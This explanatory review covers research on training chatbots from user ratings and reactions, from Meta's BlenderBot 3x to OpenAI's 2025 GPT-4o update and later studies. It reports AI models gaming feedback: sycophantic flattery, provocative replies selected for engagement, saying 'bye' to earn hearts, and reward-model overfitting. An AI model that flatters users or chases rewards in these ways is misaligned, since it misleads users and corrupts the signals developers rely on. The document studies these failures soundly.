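Before the public launch, Meta's researchers compared different kinds of feedback from people they could trust. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to use web-searching chatbots for tasks such as finding a healthy recipe or choosing gravel for a driveway. The crowdworkers marked each reply good or bad and, if it was bad, picked out the step that had failed. If they blamed the search, they wrote a better query. If they blamed the use of the results, they selected the relevant passage. Otherwise, they wrote a better reply. The researchers released the conversations as a dataset called FITS.

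The chatbots improved more when trained on corrections to the failed step than on corrections to the final reply. Crowdworkers judged 33.2% of replies from BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, to be good before this training, 40.3% after training on corrected replies and 42.0% after training on corrected steps. For SeeKeR, a chatbot that searches and answers in separate stages, the figures were 49.3%, 52.2% and 56.7%. Training on simple good-or-bad verdicts with the best method raised the share of good replies to 37.8% for BlenderBot 2 and 55.5% for SeeKeR. Combining these verdicts with corrected steps gave the best results, 47.0% and 59.1%.

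Meta trained BlenderBot 3 on these corrections, but its public site asked users for much less. The FITS researchers had expected requests for detailed feedback to put off unpaid users.

### Public ratings and paid labels

Users rated fewer than one in twenty of BlenderBot 3's messages. To label the rest, Xu and colleagues began the 2023 retraining with a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would judge a message good or bad. They tested several versions on messages that three crowdworkers had all judged the same way.

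| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Public ratings after per-user removal | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

Filtering the ratings with per-user removal eliminated about 7% of the errors, while replacing the ratings with paid labels eliminated 42%. On SafetyMix, per-user removal had nearly twice the error of per-user plus per-example removal. Xu and colleagues don't report retraining the chatbot with any other filter, so a better filter might have eliminated more errors.

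A reward model trained on 1,931 paid labels was 82.5% accurate on a separate set of messages, compared with 80.7% for one trained on about 80,000 public ratings. Adding the public ratings to the 1,931 paid labels raised accuracy to 83.8%, but adding them to 19,312 paid labels raised it by only 0.1 points.

These comparisons favour the crowdworkers' labels, because accuracy here means agreement with crowdworkers. A model trained on public ratings may have learned what the public liked, which isn't quite the same as what crowdworkers would say. Crowdworkers also labelled messages from both sides of the conversation, whereas users could rate only the bot's messages.

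The team went on to use a reward model that was also trained on existing safety datasets. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 87.5%, but its accuracy in telling safe messages from unsafe ones was 98.2%, up from 87.6%. The paper labels the public ratings in this version "organic" rather than "organic denoised", so the team may not have filtered them.

### Learning from bad replies

Good replies are easy to train on because ordinary training makes each of their words more likely, but bad replies are harder to use because nobody has supplied the words that should have been there. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) takes alternative words from the model itself.

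At each word of a bad reply, the method looks up the model's highest-scoring candidates for that position, leaving out the bad word. It picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores, and calculates:

L = log(1 + exp(b − a))

Here b is the model's score for the bad word and a is its score for the alternative. If b is 4 and a is 2, the loss is about 2.13. If training lowers b to 1, the loss falls to 0.31. The total loss adds this figure, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss on good replies. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.)

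The method penalises every word of a bad reply, including the harmless ones, and the word it favours instead may be no better. But developers can repeat the process. The retrained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the next round penalises the remaining mistakes.

### Tests on a smaller model

Xu and colleagues compared ways of using the public conversations to improve a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They measured the share of replies that the reward model classified as good, and how much the wording overlapped with replies written by lab members. Every row of the table from the third onwards also includes the existing datasets in the second row.

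| Added to the training data | Judged good by the reward model | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Existing dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All human messages from the site | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All bot messages from the site | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on public ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
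| Bot messages, labelled by the main reward model, good ones only | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| The same, good and bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

(The paper's text misprints the last reward score as 90.4%.)

Training the chatbot to imitate its users' messages made it worse, as one might expect when a third of those messages were unsuitable. The users' ratings helped little on their own, but much more once a reward model had extended them to unrated messages. A reward model trained only on public ratings helped almost as much as the main one, so the ratings look better here than they did in the accuracy test.

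Penalising bad replies barely changed the reward score (90.3% to 90.4%), though it did improve the word overlap.

The reward scores are probably too high, because the reward model that selected the training examples also scored the results. A chatbot trained this way can learn to produce whatever its reward model scores highly, whether or not people like it. Word overlap, which doesn't depend on the reward model, also rose, but only by about 1.2 points. It is a crude measure because a good reply can be worded in many ways. The team later noticed that the reward model didn't detect repeated phrases and poor punctuation, and wrote extra rules to catch them.

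### Replies to hostile users

The retraining didn't make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier classified 64.2% of the original small model's replies as safe, compared with 59.8% after training on the reward model's labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that these labels reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe.

They first tried penalising unsafe replies with the Cringe loss. The share of safe replies rose only to 64.8%, and many replies became incoherent, apparently because the model had learned what to avoid but not what to write instead. They then replaced the unsafe replies in the training data with a stock line suggesting a change of subject. This made 99.4% of replies safe, but the model used the line so often that its reward score fell to 39.7%.

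The solution was to vary the line by naming the sensitive subject, and to penalise using it in harmless conversations. The share of safe responses reached 99.6% and the reward score stayed at 90.4%. But the classifier that measured safety had also found the unsafe examples for training, so these safety figures may be inflated too.

That updated classifier had learned from the public conversations. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for finding unsafe messages in them was 98.4, against 51.4 for the old classifier. The score fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the adversarial messages from the "build it, break it, fix it" study, although Xu and colleagues write that performance on standard datasets was unaffected.

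### The full-size model

To make BlenderBot 3x, the team retrained the 175-billion-parameter model in three rounds. They used the reward model and the updated safety classifier to label the public conversations, then discarded any examples labelled good that came from users who had sent unsafe messages.

Xu and colleagues cite the SafetyMix paper for this last step, but it isn't one of that paper's six filters, which respond to labels that look false. This step excludes users because of what they wrote. Classifiers supplied the labels by this stage, so it no longer mattered whether the users had rated honestly.

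The team reports no separate test of the rule. The rule may have done harm, since it removed examples of the bot responding well to hostile users and apparently kept examples of the bot responding badly. Other researchers could test something similar, because Xu and colleagues provide a version of the data without messages from people who triggered a safety classifier.

For the main evaluation, crowdworkers judged new replies in 213 conversations that the reward model hadn't been trained on. They rated 85.3% of the original model's replies good, then 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. These human ratings are much better evidence of improvement than the reward scores. But the team chose conversations with safe contexts, so the test doesn't measure how the full-size model treats hostile users.

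It is also unclear how much the public's ratings contributed to the result, because the team didn't train a full-size model using only paid labels. The ratings had added little to the reward model once paid labels were plentiful, so the public probably helped more by supplying realistic conversations than by rating them.

Visitors to the public site also seemed to prefer the new model. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. If each model handled half of the test's 957 conversations, and these were as long as earlier ones, the difference in thumbs-down is about 13 ratings and could easily be due to chance, though the larger difference in thumbs-up is less likely to be.

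### Honest feedback that misleads

Even without trolls, sincere users can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the BlenderBot conversations but ignored the ratings and looked at what users did next. They trained classifiers to predict, for example, whether a user would reply. The small BlenderBot model then generated 20 candidate responses, and the classifier selected the one it scored highest.

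Users may reply to a message because it annoys them, and selecting for any reply made the bot more provocative. GPT-3.5 judged 24.5% of the selected messages controversial, up from 17%, and 12.5% unfriendly, up from 9%. When Pang and colleagues selected for joyful replies of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5%, though they warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

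Crowdworkers' preferences didn't reliably reveal unfriendliness. The version they preferred most strongly over the original was selected for replies of 20 words or more, and it was unfriendly as often as the version selected for any reply.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. It released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, then began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier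 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI didn't identify the ratings as the sole cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. But users' approval misled the company again when it was deciding whether to launch. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". A filter that looks for unusual raters probably wouldn't have helped, because liking the flattery wasn't unusual.

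Users may also approve of a failure because they can't see it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models serve simulated customers by day and trained them each night on the conversations that a separate model judged successful from the customers' reactions alone. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, customers couldn't see the database where the agent was supposed to make their changes. One customer thanked the agent for cancelling flights when it hadn't completed the task. 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures, and over 30 days the success rate of the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 23% to 4%.

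Misplaced thanks may explain only part of that fall. When Kongsilp trained the same model only on conversations that had really succeeded, its success rate still dropped to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the final success rates were 2% and 35%.

In a simulated online shop, polite feedback caused problems even when customers knew the result. One version of the judging model treated "thank you so much for trying" as a sign of success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict. Four of five runs kept performing well for two weeks, but they had deteriorated badly by day 60, for reasons that remain unclear.

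Feedback is likely to be more dependable when users can inspect the result and have to work with it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files, rather than on ratings. Developers then accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

### Meta's later work

In 2025, Meta returned to learning from users' reactions, this time with its Meta AI assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites BlenderBot 3x as a precedent. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to only about one in a thousand. They then used this model, along with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a version of Llama 3, and tested different weightings on live users.

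Users gave 28% more hearts when hearts had the heaviest weight, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a lighter weight, users gave 9.7% more hearts and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. Safety scores also fell in both cases.

The most heavily trained version also said "bye" more often, in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

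Han and colleagues largely gave up on filtering the feedback. Their reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Removing such examples with a safety classifier made little difference, so they kept the adversarial data and relied on the safety reward to offset it.

Another Meta team, which included Jing Xu and Jason Weston from the BlenderBot project, used people's follow-up messages instead of ratings. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), they analysed a million ChatGPT conversations and found that in 26.5% of messages, users asked for another attempt and gave some idea of what to change. Their method has the model rewrite its earlier reply using that message, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. The messages provide some of the specific correction that the FITS researchers had paid crowdworkers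 to give. In a test on maths problems, where simulated users pointed out which step was wrong, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Jin and colleagues found they still had to filter the data for quality. To guard against harmful suggestions, one of their checks discards a user's rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original reply. Like most of the 2022 filters, this check gives the model's output priority over the user's feedback when the two conflict.
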